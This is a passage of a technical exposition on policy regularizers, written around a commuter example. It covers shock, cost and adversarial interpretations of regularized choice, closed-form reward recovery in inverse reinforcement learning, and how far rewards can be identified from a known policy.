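Under one reading of a regularizer, the commuter makes no mistakes. Each morning the commuter gets information that the observer lacks, such as a traffic report, which adds a shock ε(a) to the value of each road. The commuter then takes the road with the highest total, but the choices look random to the observer. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential, the result is exactly the softmax policy.

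Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that this link to regularizers holds for any joint distribution of shocks, including a correlated one, whose density is positive everywhere and does not depend on the values, provided that the choice probabilities vary smoothly. For each such distribution, some steep convex regularizer produces the same probabilities. The proof starts from the fact that a slight increase in the value of road b moves choices from road a to road b only on mornings when the two were tied for best, and a slight increase in the value of a moves choices from b to a on those same mornings. Because the two effects are equal, the probabilities are the gradient of a single function, the average value of the best road after the shocks. This function is convex, and its conjugate is the regularizer.

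Under this reading, Ω* is the commuter's average payoff from choosing the best road each day after seeing that day's shocks. With roads worth 1, 0.5 and −1 and Gumbel shocks that average zero, this payoff is 1.555. Always taking the first road would give an average of only 1, so the commuter gains 0.555 by responding to the shocks.

The converse is false, since some steep convex regularizers match no distribution of shocks. Improving a rival road always lowers the probability of choosing a given road. Under random shocks, the drop must be smaller if a second rival has also improved, because on some mornings the demonstrator would already have switched to that second rival. Similar conditions, with alternating signs, apply to larger groups of rivals. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the logarithmic regularizer, which Harsanyi studied in 1973, matches no distribution of shocks when there are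 four or more actions.

Fudenberg and colleagues give a numerical example in which the logarithmic regularizer produces choices that no distribution of shocks to the options' values can explain. With τ = 1, an option worth −1 is chosen with probability 0.191 when the only alternative is worth 3. Adding an option worth 0 lowers this probability to 0.177, and adding a second option worth 0 lowers it to 0.161. Random shocks cannot explain why the second addition lowers the probability by more than the first.

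A shock model need not have an additive regularizer. Independent normal shocks give the probit model, a standard alternative to softmax. By Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem, probit has a convex regularizer for each fixed set of options, but one additive regularizer may not work across sets. Fudenberg and colleagues compare a set with two options worth about 1.13 and one worth 0 to a set with one option worth 1.13 and six worth 0. Under probit, a good option is chosen slightly more often in the second set (with probability 0.457 against 0.453) and a bad one slightly less often (0.090 against 0.095). The sets therefore can't be ranked consistently by strength of competition, so no single cost function c can fit both.

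Sparsemax lies outside Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem because shocks with positive density everywhere make every road the best on some mornings, while sparsemax can give a road zero probability. Bounded shocks allow zero probabilities, but they still cannot reproduce sparsemax fully if they are independent and identically distributed. At τ = 1, sparsemax takes a road worth 0.2 on 10% of mornings when the only alternative is worth 1, and on 15% when the only alternative is worth 0.9, but never when both alternatives are open. Under such shocks, a road that sometimes beats each alternative separately must sometimes beat both at once.

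### The cost of avoiding errors

In a second reading, the commuter does make mistakes and could avoid them only with effort. Choosing at random takes no effort, and Ω measures the attention or precision needed to do better. Fudenberg and colleagues trace this idea to van Damme (1991) and to Mattsson and Weibull (2002). Ortega and Braun (2013) give a related account in which the effort goes into processing information.

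If the uniform policy has zero penalty, the Shannon penalty of a policy over three roads is log 3 minus its entropy. At τ = 1 the softmax commuter incurs a penalty of 0.21 to raise the average value from 0.17 to 0.67. Perfect precision would raise it to 1, but with a penalty of 1.10, which exceeds the gain. Because Shannon entropy is steep, the marginal penalty for reducing an error grows without bound as its probability approaches zero, even though the total penalty for perfect precision is finite.

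The shock and cost readings can justify different regularizers even when both lead to softmax at a single junction. If each road has its own daily shock, more roads mean more chances of a good one, which justifies the Shannon bonus of log n for n equally good roads. If the regularizer is a cost of control, extra roads should bring no such bonus. Subtracting log n at each junction removes the bonus without affecting the odds there, but it changes which junctions the commuter heads for. Suppose one road leads to work and is worth 1, while another leads to a junction with ten roads worth 0 each. With τ = 1 and no discounting, a commuter with the bonus goes to the junction 79% of the time, and one without it goes 27% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that choices from a single set cannot show whether a person prefers larger sets.

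The cost reading also gives a reason to doubt sparsemax as a model of limited attention. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people with limited cognitive resources will distinguish less sharply among options when there are strong competitors, which they call decreasing selectivity. Under a Tsallis regularizer with q below 1, the odds between two actions become more even as competition increases. With q above 1, which includes sparsemax, they become less even, as in the change from 3:1 to 4:1. This argument rests on plausibility, though, and they note that relatively little empirical work has examined how the number of options affects choice probabilities.

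### Hedging against an adversary

The third reading treats random choice as deliberate. The commuter is unsure of the roads' values and imagines an adversary who will lower the value of whichever road the commuter favours. The adversary responds to the probability of each road being chosen but does not know which one the commuter will take on a given day, so the commuter limits the loss by spreading their choices across the roads.

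The set of changes open to this adversary follows from the conjugate. A continuous convex function equals the conjugate of its conjugate, so

Ω(p) = maxₓ { Σ p(a) x(a) − Ω*(x) }

Adding a constant to every entry of x raises both terms equally. The maximum is therefore the same if x ranges only over lists with Ω*(x) ≤ 0 and the second term is dropped. Writing Δ = τx for the reduction in each action's value turns the regularized problem into

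maxₚ min_Δ Σ p(a)(Q(a) − Δ(a)), subject to Ω*(Δ/τ) ≤ 0

It helps to shift Ω by a constant so that the uniform policy has a penalty of zero, which makes leaving the values alone one of the adversary's options. For Shannon entropy, the constraint then says that the average of exp(Δ(a)/τ) over the actions is at most 1. For q = 2 it becomes

Σ_K (λ² − x(a)²) ≥ 1/n

where x = Δ/τ, and K and λ are the support and threshold that sparsemax assigns to the list x at strength 1.

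Under both constraints, the adversary has to raise some values in order to lower others. With three roads and τ = 1, lowering one road's value by 0.3 requires raising each of the other two by at least 0.19 under Shannon entropy and 0.38 under q = 2, if both rise equally. Under Shannon entropy, the reduction can get arbitrarily close to log 3, about 1.10, but the required increases grow without limit. Under q = 2, the reduction can be at most 1/3, which the adversary reaches by adding 2/3 to each of the other values. At q = ½, the limit on the reduction is 2.93. A demonstrator with a lower q is hedging against larger errors in the values.

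For the commuter's values (1, 0.5, −1), the worst-case adversary under Shannon entropy lowers the first road by 0.54 and the second by 0.04, and raises the third by 1.46. All three are then worth 0.456, so the commuter has no reason to change the mix. Under q = 2, the adversary lowers the first road by 0.27 and raises the second by 0.23, which makes both worth 0.729. Raising the third road by 0.48 is enough to satisfy the constraint. That road is then worth −0.52, so the commuter still avoids it.

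Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive these worst cases for sequential problems, using the KL divergence and a family of divergences that includes the Tsallis regularizers up to scaling. They prove that the perturbed values are equal across all actions the optimal policy uses, but may differ for actions it leaves out. They also prove that, for every reward in the allowed set, a policy earns at least the value of its regularized objective under the original reward. A stronger regularizer widens the set but lowers this guaranteed minimum.

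In one grid-world example, an agent receives a reward of 5 at a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

The constant in Ω affects this interpretation but not the choice at a given state. Without the shift, the Shannon constraint is Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1, which forces every value up and rules out the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues find robustness to increases alone unsatisfying and recommend measuring the divergence from a uniform policy instead. Fudenberg and colleagues use the version with increases. In their account, Nature adds the largest bonuses to the options a person is least likely to pick, and the person randomizes to avoid regretting the options not chosen.

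A regularizer also does not determine a unique adversary. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) shows that regularized MDPs are a special case of planning for the worst reward in a given set. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the set that Derman and colleagues associate with the KL divergence is smaller than the one Brekelmans and colleagues derive and has a different shape, yet both lead to the same regularized objective. Behaviour that fits the regularizer therefore cannot show which errors the demonstrator had in mind.

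Some evidence suggests that people randomize on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues cite lottery experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in which a large majority of subjects gave different answers when asked the same question several times in a row, even though they knew it would repeat. This happened mostly on hard questions, and 29% of subjects chose to pay for a coin flip at least once. The results count against a pure shock model, since tastes are unlikely to change within moments. They support hedging in general but do not favour Shannon entropy over any other regularizer.

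### Worst-case prediction

Lee and colleagues give a different worst-case argument for Tsallis entropy, which concerns the observer's predictions. The Brier score of a forecast π, when the demonstrator takes action a, is

½ Σ_b (1{b = a} − π(b))²

where 1{b = a} is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Their theorem is that the policy with the highest causal Tsallis entropy at q = 2, among those that match the demonstrator's average features, minimizes the worst expected Brier score that nature can impose. They write the matching constraint on the forecaster's policy. In the robust Bayes theory that they extend, the constraint restricts nature's choice, and the argument needs this version.

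Suppose the observer knows only that the commuter's average value in the single choice is 0.875. The policies that fit are (0.75 + 3t, 0.25 − 4t, t), with t between 0 and 0.0625. Tsallis entropy is highest at t = 0, which gives the sparsemax policy. As a forecast, this policy has a worst expected Brier score of 0.1875 across the policies that fit. The softmax-shaped forecast with the same average, about (0.767, 0.227, 0.006), has a worst score of 0.1879.

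The advantage is tiny and depends on the scoring rule. For Shannon entropy, the corresponding rule is the logarithmic score, which is the negative log of the probability given to the action taken. Under that rule, the sparsemax forecast has an infinite worst-case loss because it gives the third road zero probability, while the commuter could take that road on up to 6.25% of mornings and still match the average. The theorem gives an observer who cares about the Brier score a reason to use sparsemax, but no reason to think that demonstrators follow sparsemax themselves.

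### Mistakes outside these models

Systematic bias is the clearest omission from the regularizers discussed so far. They all treat actions symmetrically, so swapping the probabilities of two actions leaves Ω unchanged. If a policy gave the worse of two actions the higher probability, swapping them would raise the expected value without changing Ω, so the most frequent action must be a best one. If a commuter takes the motorway most mornings because they habitually overrate it, an observer using these regularizers will infer that the motorway is best, even though another road is better. A fixed reference policy that already favours the motorway can represent the habit, but the observer has to know that policy.

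A false belief distorts the action values before regularization. If the commuter wrongly thinks the bridge is closed half the time, the commuter computes those values with the wrong transition law. The penalty Ω depends only on action probabilities, not on the transition law. As Derman and colleagues note, policy regularization covers uncertainty about rewards but not about the dynamics. An observer who uses the true closure rate would conclude that the commuter dislikes the bridge.

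Epsilon-greedy choice fails for another reason. An epsilon-greedy commuter takes the best road with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all roads. With three roads and ε = 0.1, the policy is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033), whether the third road is worth −1 or −100. How bad an error is has no effect on how often it happens, so an observer who assumes a symmetric regularizer would infer that the second and third roads are equally valuable. The policy also jumps when a different road becomes the best, whereas under a strictly convex regularizer the probabilities change continuously with the values.

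A steep regularizer can still come close to epsilon-greedy choice. If the random shocks to action values are nearly always tiny and occasionally enormous, choices are almost epsilon-greedy over a wide range of values, and Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem guarantees a regularizer that produces the same choices. A convex penalty that is zero when every probability is at least ε/n and infinite otherwise gives epsilon-greedy choice exactly, but it is not strictly convex, so the solution is not unique when the best actions tie. None of the Tsallis regularizers has this shape.

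Additive regularizers also can't model context effects. Under them, adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one, because the new option's probability has to come from the others. People sometimes violate this rule, which economists call regularity. Fudenberg and colleagues also mention choice overload, in which shoppers are less likely to buy anything from a larger display. To model such cases, they let the regularizer depend on the particular options or on the size of the set.

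Errors that persist over time are a further problem. In a regularized MDP, the commuter draws a fresh action at each visit to a junction, so a mistake on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely. But someone who has forgotten about the roadworks will take the same bad road all week. The regularized commuter's action values also account for future mistakes. A person who expects to drive perfectly from the next junction on would value the roads differently, and no choice of Ω in the standard objective represents that overconfidence.

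## How is a reward computed from a policy that is fully known?

Suppose the demonstrator really does maximize reward minus a policy regularizer, and the observer knows both the regularizer Ω and the exact policy π_E in every state. The inverse problem is then easier than planning. For every action with positive probability, the first-order conditions give

Q(s,a) = τ ∂Ω/∂p(a) + λ(s)

An observer who knows the policy can find the gaps between action values by evaluating the regularizer's derivative at each action's probability. The observer doesn't have to search for the normalizer λ(s), as a planner does, because the known probabilities already sum to one. For the commuter's policy at q = ½, (0.482, 0.350, 0.168), the derivatives are −2.88, −3.38 and −4.88. The gaps between them are 0.5 and 1.5, which match the gaps between the true values 1, 0.5 and −1.

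The gaps do not settle the level λ(s) in each state, and an action value also includes the future as well as the reward.

### A closed-form reward

Jeon and colleagues prove that π_E is optimal for the reward

r_E(s,a) = τ { ∇Ω(a) − Σ_b π_E(b|s) ∇Ω(b) + Ω(π_E(·|s)) }

Here ∇Ω(a) is the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of action a, evaluated at the demonstrator's policy. The reward of an action is ∇Ω(a) minus its average under that policy, plus the value of Ω there, all multiplied by τ. From here on, τ is 1.

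For Shannon entropy, the gradient is log π_E(a|s) + 1. Its average under the policy is Ω + 1, so subtracting the average and adding Ω leaves

r_E(s,a) = log π_E(a|s)

The softmax commuter's rewards are then −0.555, −1.055 and −2.555. Each is below its true value by 1.555, which is the conjugate Ω* evaluated at the true values.

With Ω(p) = ½ Σ p(a)², the gradient is the probability itself. The sparsemax policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) has an average gradient of 0.625 and an Ω of 0.3125, so each reward is the action's probability minus 0.3125:

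r_E = (0.4375, −0.0625, −0.3125)

The gap between the first two roads is correct at 0.5, but the gap between the second and third is 0.25 instead of 1.5. Adding 0.5625 to all three rewards gives (1, 0.5, 0.25), which has the right values for the two roads the commuter uses and puts the third exactly at the sparsemax threshold of 0.25. The formula assigns the unused road the highest value it could have without the commuter ever taking it, but lower values would fit equally well. Using ½(Σ p² − 1) as the regularizer, as in the Tsallis family, would lower all three rewards by 0.5 without changing the gaps.

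Under Shannon entropy, which is steep, an action that the demonstrator never takes would need a reward of minus infinity.

The formula produces a reward for any differentiable Ω, even one the demonstrator does not use. For the softmax policy (0.574, 0.348, 0.078), the two reward gaps between successive roads are 0.5 and 1.5 under Shannon entropy, 0.23 and 0.27 at q = 2, and 0.75 and 3.79 at q = ½. Each set of rewards reproduces the policy exactly under its own regularizer.

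### The proof

A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex function at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another. For two distributions p and p_E, it is

D(p‖p_E) = Ω(p) − Ω(p_E) − Σ_a ∇Ω(a) (p(a) − p_E(a))

with the gradient at p_E. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so D is never negative. If Ω is strictly convex, D is zero only when p = p_E.

Now give an agent the reward r_E and let it follow any policy π. In one state, let p be the agent's distribution over actions and p_E the demonstrator's. The agent's expected reward there is

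Σ_a p(a) ∇Ω(a) − Σ_a p_E(a) ∇Ω(a) + Ω(p_E)

Subtracting the agent's own regularizer, Ω(p), leaves exactly −D(p‖p_E). Adding up the discounted terms along the agent's path turns the whole objective into

J(r_E,π) = −E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ D(π(·|sₜ)‖π_E(·|sₜ)) ]

No policy can score above zero, and π_E scores exactly zero. The optimal policy is unique, so it must be π_E.

With this reward, an agent that maximizes the regularized objective in effect imitates the demonstrator, and Ω determines how much each kind of deviation lowers the objective. For Ω = ½ Σ p², the divergence is half the squared distance between the two policies' probabilities. An agent that always takes the first road gets a reward of 0.4375 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of −0.0625. Its squared distance from the demonstrator's policy, (0.75, 0.25, 0), is 0.125, so the divergence is 0.0625. For Shannon entropy, the divergence is the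 KL divergence of the agent's policy from the demonstrator's.

Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to continuous actions by replacing sums over actions with integrals over a density. Suppose a driver's steering follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Under Shannon entropy, the reward is the log density, which falls from −0.92 at the mean to −5.4 at three standard deviations and −51 at ten. If the regularizer is instead half the integral of the squared density, the reward is the density minus 0.141. It falls from 0.26 at the mean to −0.137 at three standard deviations and then hardly changes. From the same steering data, we would infer that extreme errors are far worse than moderate ones under the first regularizer, but only about as bad under the second.

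The divergences behave the same way. For two normal policies with standard deviation 1, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between their means, while the q = 2 divergence levels off at about 0.28. This helps explain why, in plots by Jeon and colleagues, the region of low divergence around a normal demonstrator narrows as q rises from 1 to 2. They scaled each plot to its own maximum, so the plots can be compared by shape but not by absolute divergence.

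### The terms shared by all actions

The second and third terms of the formula are the same for every action in a state, so they don't affect a single choice. In a sequential problem, however, they affect which states are attractive.

Suppose one road from the home junction leads to junction A and another to junction B, and the commuter takes each half the time. A and B each have two roads, and the drive ends after either one. The commuter always takes the same road at A but takes each road half the time at B. With Ω = ½ Σ p² and only the gradient as the reward, A has a regularized value of 0.5 and B has 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the road to A is therefore worth 0.225 more than the road to B, and the agent takes it 61% of the time. The agent favors junctions where the commuter is more predictable, although the commuter never showed that preference. The full formula gives both junctions a value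 of zero, so the agent splits evenly at home, as the commuter does.

For Shannon entropy, the gradient alone is log π_E(a|s) + 1, which differs from the full formula by the same constant everywhere. Someone who has only worked with Shannon entropy could therefore easily miss the need for the formula's other terms.

### Why the formula needs no transition model

Under r_E, every state has a regularized value of zero because the largest possible value of −D is zero. The term γE[V(s′)] therefore disappears from the action value, and Q(s,a) equals r_E(s,a). The observer can therefore compute the reward from the policy without knowing where any action leads.

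The earlier solution by Geist and colleagues does need the transition law. As Jeon and colleagues restate it, the observer first finds any list of action values Q_E(s,·) for which π_E is the optimal policy. The observer then subtracts the discounted value of the next state:

r(s,a) = Q_E(s,a) − γ E[Ω*(Q_E(s′,·))]

This is the regularized Bellman equation solved for the reward. For the softmax commuter, (1, 0.5, −1) is a valid Q_E, and the rewards are the same if the problem ends when the commuter reaches work. If every route leads back to the same junction the next morning and γ = 0.9, the rewards become about (−0.40, −0.90, −2.40). Finding Q_E is also difficult because it requires inverting ∇Ω*, which has no closed form for most regularizers.

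Jeon and colleagues remove both difficulties. Potential shaping with φ(s) = −Ω*(Q_E(s,·)) cancels the term for the next state and leaves

Q_E(s,a) − Ω*(Q_E(s,·))

The reward is the action value minus the state value, known as the advantage. Q_E(s,·) can be set to the gradient of Ω at π_E, because the distribution π that maximizes the expected value of this gradient under π, minus Ω(π), also minimizes the Bregman divergence from π_E, and so is π_E itself. Substituting this gradient for Q_E gives the reward in closed form.

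Any further shaping of r_E by a function φ gives another solution. All state values under r_E are zero, and shaping raises the value of each state by φ(s), so φ is the value function of the new reward. Choosing a shaped solution therefore means choosing each state's value. On repeated mornings with Shannon entropy, the home junction's true value is 15.55. Shaping by that amount adds (1 − 0.9) × 15.55 = 1.555 to each reward and recovers the true rewards (1, 0.5, −1). An observer who sees only choices doesn't know this value, and in a larger network would also need the transition law to do the shaping. Jeon and colleagues' lemma on shaping gives two versions of the formula, one of which omits the discount factor γ. This must be a slip, since without γ the added terms no longer cancel along a path and the optimal policy can change.

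The formula yields a reward that explains the behaviour, but not necessarily the demonstrator's own reward. Because the values are zero in every state, r_E makes π_E optimal under every transition law. If the first road became a permanent dead end, an agent with r_E would still take it as often as before, while a commuter who wanted to get to work would not.

### The same reward from occupancy measures

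The three terms of the formula also come from a single derivative. Let ν(s) be the discounted frequency of visits to state s, the sum of μ(s,a) over actions. The regularizer that Ω induces on occupancy measures is its average over visited states:

f(μ) = Σ_s ν(s) Ω(π(·|s)), where π(a|s) = μ(s,a)/ν(s)

The regularized objective is then Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) − f(μ), up to the factor 1 − γ. Setting the reward equal to the gradient of f at the demonstrator's occupancy measure makes that measure optimal.

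Raising μ(s,a) slightly changes f in two ways. The agent visits s more often and so incurs the regularizer there more often, which contributes Ω(π(·|s)). The agent's choices in s also shift towards a, which contributes ∇Ω(a) minus the average gradient. The visit frequency ν(s) cancels from this second contribution because the same increase in μ(s,a) changes the action probabilities less in a state that the agent visits often. The two contributions add up to r_E(s,a).

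Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the same gradient and let Ω vary by state, which covers the KL divergence from a reference policy. The conjugate of f at a reward r is the maximum regularized objective under r, scaled by 1 − γ. The gradient of the conjugate at r is the optimal occupancy measure, which solves the planning problem. The gradient of f solves the inverse problem by mapping an occupancy measure back to a reward.

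With the reward r_E, the objective also becomes minus a Bregman divergence between the two occupancy measures. It equals

Σ_s ν(s) D(π(·|s)‖π_E(·|s))

where ν counts the agent's visits and not the demonstrator's. An agent that stays away from a junction loses nothing by having the wrong policy there. To stay away, though, it usually has to deviate from the demonstrator somewhere earlier.

### Strict convexity

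f must be strictly convex for this divergence to be zero only at the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Jeon and colleagues doubted that a strictly convex Ω always makes f strictly convex, and cited proofs only for Shannon entropy and the q = 2 regularizer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for every strictly convex Ω (Proposition 3.1).

The proof mixes two occupancy measures. In a state that both visit, the mixture's policy is a weighted average of the two policies, with weights that depend on how often each one visits that state. Because Ω is convex, its value at the averaged policy is at most the weighted average of its values at the two policies. Multiplying by the mixture's visits to each state and summing over states gives the same inequality for f. The inequality is strict if the two policies differ in some state that both visit.

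The proof as written is slightly too broad because it covers any two different lists of nonnegative numbers. Doubling every entry of μ leaves the policy unchanged and doubles f, so f is linear in that direction. Even among lists that sum to one, f is linear between two lists with the same choice probabilities but different proportions of visits to the junctions. Jeon and colleagues' doubt is therefore justified on that larger set, and it applies to Shannon entropy as well.

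The result does hold for the occupancy measures that are possible in a given environment, which is all that planning requires. Any two such measures have the same distribution over starting states. If their policies agreed in every state that both visit, the policies would take the same actions at the start, reach the same states with the same probabilities, agree again there, and so on, so the two measures would be identical. The policies of two different measures must therefore disagree in some state that both visit, which makes the inequality strict.

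Strong convexity, which sets a minimum on how sharply a function curves, does not generally carry over to f, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note for Shannon entropy. A junction that accounts for a thousandth of all visits has a thousandth of the weight in f, so two policies can differ greatly there while f stays almost flat between them.

### Inversion in dynamic discrete choice

Economists solved a version of this problem well before maximum entropy IRL. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person or firm chooses repeatedly among a few options, and the value of each option includes a random shock that the econometrician cannot see. Hotz and Miller (1993) showed that the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the options' values. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) states their result as a one-to-one relationship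 between the list of value differences and the list of probabilities. For Gumbel shocks, which give the softmax policy, the relationship is

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

The gap depends on the distribution assumed for the shocks. If the commuter takes the better of two roads on 62% of mornings, standard Gumbel shocks imply a gap of 0.49, while independent standard normal shocks imply 0.43.

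By Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem, the convex conjugate of the average payoff after the shocks is a regularizer that produces the same choices. Its gradient turns the choice probabilities back into values, up to a constant shared by all options, which is why the inversion works for shocks in general. Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2016) generalized Hotz and Miller's inversion in this convex-conjugate form in *Duality in Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models*, which *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) cites. Inversion takes one derivative per action if the model starts from a simple formula for Ω, but if it starts from a distribution of shocks, the matching Ω often has no formula and the inversion has to be done numerically.

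According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the inversion relies on shocks that add to the options' values and can be arbitrarily large. Additivity is convenient but not always plausible. For example, when firms compete with differentiated products, an unobserved demand shock does not simply add to a firm's profit. Kristensen, Nesheim and de Paula (2015) showed that the inversion does not need additivity if every combination of payoffs across the options is possible. Arbitrarily large shocks, like a steep regularizer, give every option some probability. Sparsemax has neither, so the inversion fails for the commuter's unused third road.

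To get from value differences to rewards, economists fix the missing level by assumption. They choose one anchor action in each state, such as a firm's option to do nothing, and set its reward to zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the calculation for the softmax case. The value of a state is the anchor's action value minus the log of its probability, so with a(s) as the anchor action in state s,

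V(s) = −log π_E(a(s)|s) + γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. The equation is linear in V, so solving it takes no maximization. One can also estimate V by simulating an agent that always takes the anchor action and adding up the discounted values of −log π_E along the way. Simulating the demonstrator's own choices would solve a different equation. For another regularizer, −r_E(s,a(s)) replaces −log π_E(a(s)|s). Once V is known, shaping r_E with φ = V gives the reward. This last step requires the transition law for every action, which the closed-form reward avoids.

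In the example of the commuter's repeated mornings, with Shannon entropy and γ = 0.9, using the third road as the anchor gives V = 2.555 + 0.9V, so V is 25.55 and the rewards are (2, 1.5, 0). Each is 1 too high because the third road's true reward is −1. In a network with many junctions, the error from a wrong anchor can differ from state to state. It is still a form of potential shaping, so no one can detect it from the demonstrator's choices in that environment.

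## Which rewards can behaviour in one environment tell apart?

Even an exactly known policy does not determine a single reward, because potential shaping turns any reward that fits into others that fit equally well. Whether there is any further ambiguity depends on the regularizer. Suppose the observer knows the regularizer, its strength, the transition law and the exact policy in every state the demonstrator visits. Under Shannon entropy, shaping is then the only ambiguity. Under sparsemax, the observer also cannot determine the value of an action the demonstrator never takes, only an upper limit on it.

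### The Shannon case

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, list every reward that fits a given policy under Shannon entropy. If the policy gives every action positive probability, the rewards that fit are exactly

r(s,a) = τ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Each v gives one reward, and v is the regularized value function of that reward.

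Each of these rewards makes π_E optimal because it is the closed-form reward shaped by v. No other reward does, because if π_E is optimal for a reward with value function v, the softmax formula gives τ log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s), and writing out Q gives the reward above.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n reward values free. A city with 100 junctions and three roads out of each has 300 reward values and 200 independent probabilities, which leaves 100 reward values free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models.

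The free values make it hard to tell a road's own reward from the reward of what follows it. A commuter who avoids a bridge may dislike the bridge itself or the road leading to it, and would make the same choices in either case.

Setting v to zero gives the reward τ log π_E, under which the future doesn't affect any choice. Maximum entropy methods do not set v to zero in general, although Cao and colleagues suggest that they do so tacitly, as if the demonstrator were myopic. In the earlier example of three equally good paths, the model gives the shared first road a higher probability because of the choice that comes later.

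### A condition for every regularizer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result in 2023 to any convex regularizer. As before, let f(μ) be the average value of the regularizer over the states that an agent with occupancy measure μ visits. They proved that μ is optimal for a reward r if and only if r is the sum of an element of the subdifferential of f at μ and an element of the normal cone at μ.

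The subdifferential of f at μ is the set of slopes of all planes that touch f at μ and never rise above it. Where f is smooth, there is only one such plane, and its slope is the gradient. This gradient equals the closed-form reward r_E when μ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. At a kink there are many such planes. Where f becomes infinitely steep there are none, so no reward fits.

The normal cone describes the limits on what the agent can do. It contains every change h to the reward under which no feasible occupancy measure μ′ would collect more than μ does:

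Σ h(s,a) (μ′(s,a) − μ(s,a)) ≤ 0 for every feasible μ′

For the commuter's single choice, the feasible policies form a triangle with one road at each corner. Inside the triangle, the normal cone contains only changes that add the same amount to every road's reward, since any other change would give the commuter a reason to shift probability between roads. On the edge where the third road has probability zero, the cone also contains changes that lower that road's reward, because the commuter cannot take it any less often. At the corner where the commuter always takes the first road, the cone also contains changes that lower the reward of either or both of the other roads.

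The theorem follows from first-order conditions. Suppose f is smooth, and let the agent move a small part of the way from μ towards another feasible μ′. The regularized objective changes at the rate

Σ (r(s,a) − ∇f(μ)(s,a)) (μ′(s,a) − μ(s,a))

If this rate is positive for some μ′, then μ is not optimal. If it is never positive, μ is optimal, because a concave function that does not rise at the start of a straight line cannot rise later along it. So μ is optimal exactly when r − ∇f(μ) is in the normal cone. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use convex conjugates to prove the same result for regularizers that are not differentiable everywhere.

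The conditions that define the policy in each state give a more explicit version. In a visited state, Q(s,a) equals τ ∂Ω/∂p(a) + λ(s) for every action the demonstrator uses, and is at most that for the others. Let κ(s,a) be the shortfall, which is never negative and is zero for used actions. Averaging over the demonstrator's actions and subtracting τΩ gives V(s), which allows us to eliminate λ(s). Writing Q as the reward plus the discounted future value then gives

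r(s,a) = r_E(s,a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − κ(s,a)

Here r_E is the gradient of f, the two terms in V are potential shaping, and −κ is the rest of the normal cone. Under Shannon entropy, r_E is τ log π_E and κ is zero, which gives the formula of Cao and colleagues.

The theorem also covers a demonstrator with no regularizer. Then r_E is zero, and if the commuter always takes the first road, any values fit as long as no other road is better, including equal values for all three roads.

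A kink in the regularizer can make part of the reward impossible to recover, even when the demonstrator uses every action. Suppose a commuter choosing between two roads has the q = 2 Tsallis regularizer at τ = 1, plus a penalty of 0.3|p − ½|, where p is the probability of taking the first road. The commuter then takes each road half the time whenever their values differ by 0.3 or less. An observer who sees an even split can infer only that the difference is no more than 0.3.

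Rewards may also depend on where an action leads. If the bridge is closed on one morning in ten, the commuter might mind the bridge road a little when it is open and a great deal when it is closed. Behaviour depends only on the average of these two rewards, so we cannot recover each one from it. With n states and k actions, this leaves another nk(n − 1) numbers undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give n(nk − 1), but this must be a slip, since there are nk averages, one for each state and action, rather than n.

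### Steep regularizers

Under a steep regularizer every action has positive probability, so κ is zero in every state the demonstrator visits. If the regularizer is also differentiable and every state is reachable, the demonstrator visits every state, and the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. In their abstract, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to entropy regularization, but their corollary covers every steep regularizer, including the KL divergence from a reference policy that gives every action positive probability and the Tsallis regularizers with q below 1.

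A steep regularizer guarantees that the policy uses every action, whatever the reward. The q = 2 regularizer is not steep, but its policy can still do so for some rewards. At τ = 5 the commuter's policy is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which uses all three roads, so multiplying the differences between successive probabilities by 5 recovers the correct reward gaps of 0.5 and 1.5.

### Upper limits for unused actions

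Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two regularizers on a single choice between actions with rewards 0 and 2. Under Shannon entropy, the policy is (0.12, 0.88), and the regularizer's gradient at that policy is (−1.13, 0.87). Its entries differ by 2, as the rewards do, so the policy determines the rewards up to an additive constant.

With the regularizer ½ Σ p², the policy is (0, 1) and the gradient is also (0, 1), with a gap of only 1. The true reward, (0, 2), still fits because adding 1 to both entries of the gradient gives (1, 2), and lowering the reward of the unused action by 1 then gives (0, 2). Any other reward with a gap of at least 1, such as (0, 1) or (0, 100), fits just as well. With a smaller gap, the agent would sometimes take the worse action. If we plot the two actions' rewards against each other, the rewards that fit form a line under Shannon entropy and a half-plane under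 the squared norm.

The same is true of the sparsemax commuter at τ = 1. If we set the first road's value to 1, the second road's must be 0.5, and the third road's can be anything up to 0.25, the value the closed-form reward gives it. Its true value, −1, corresponds to κ = 1.25.

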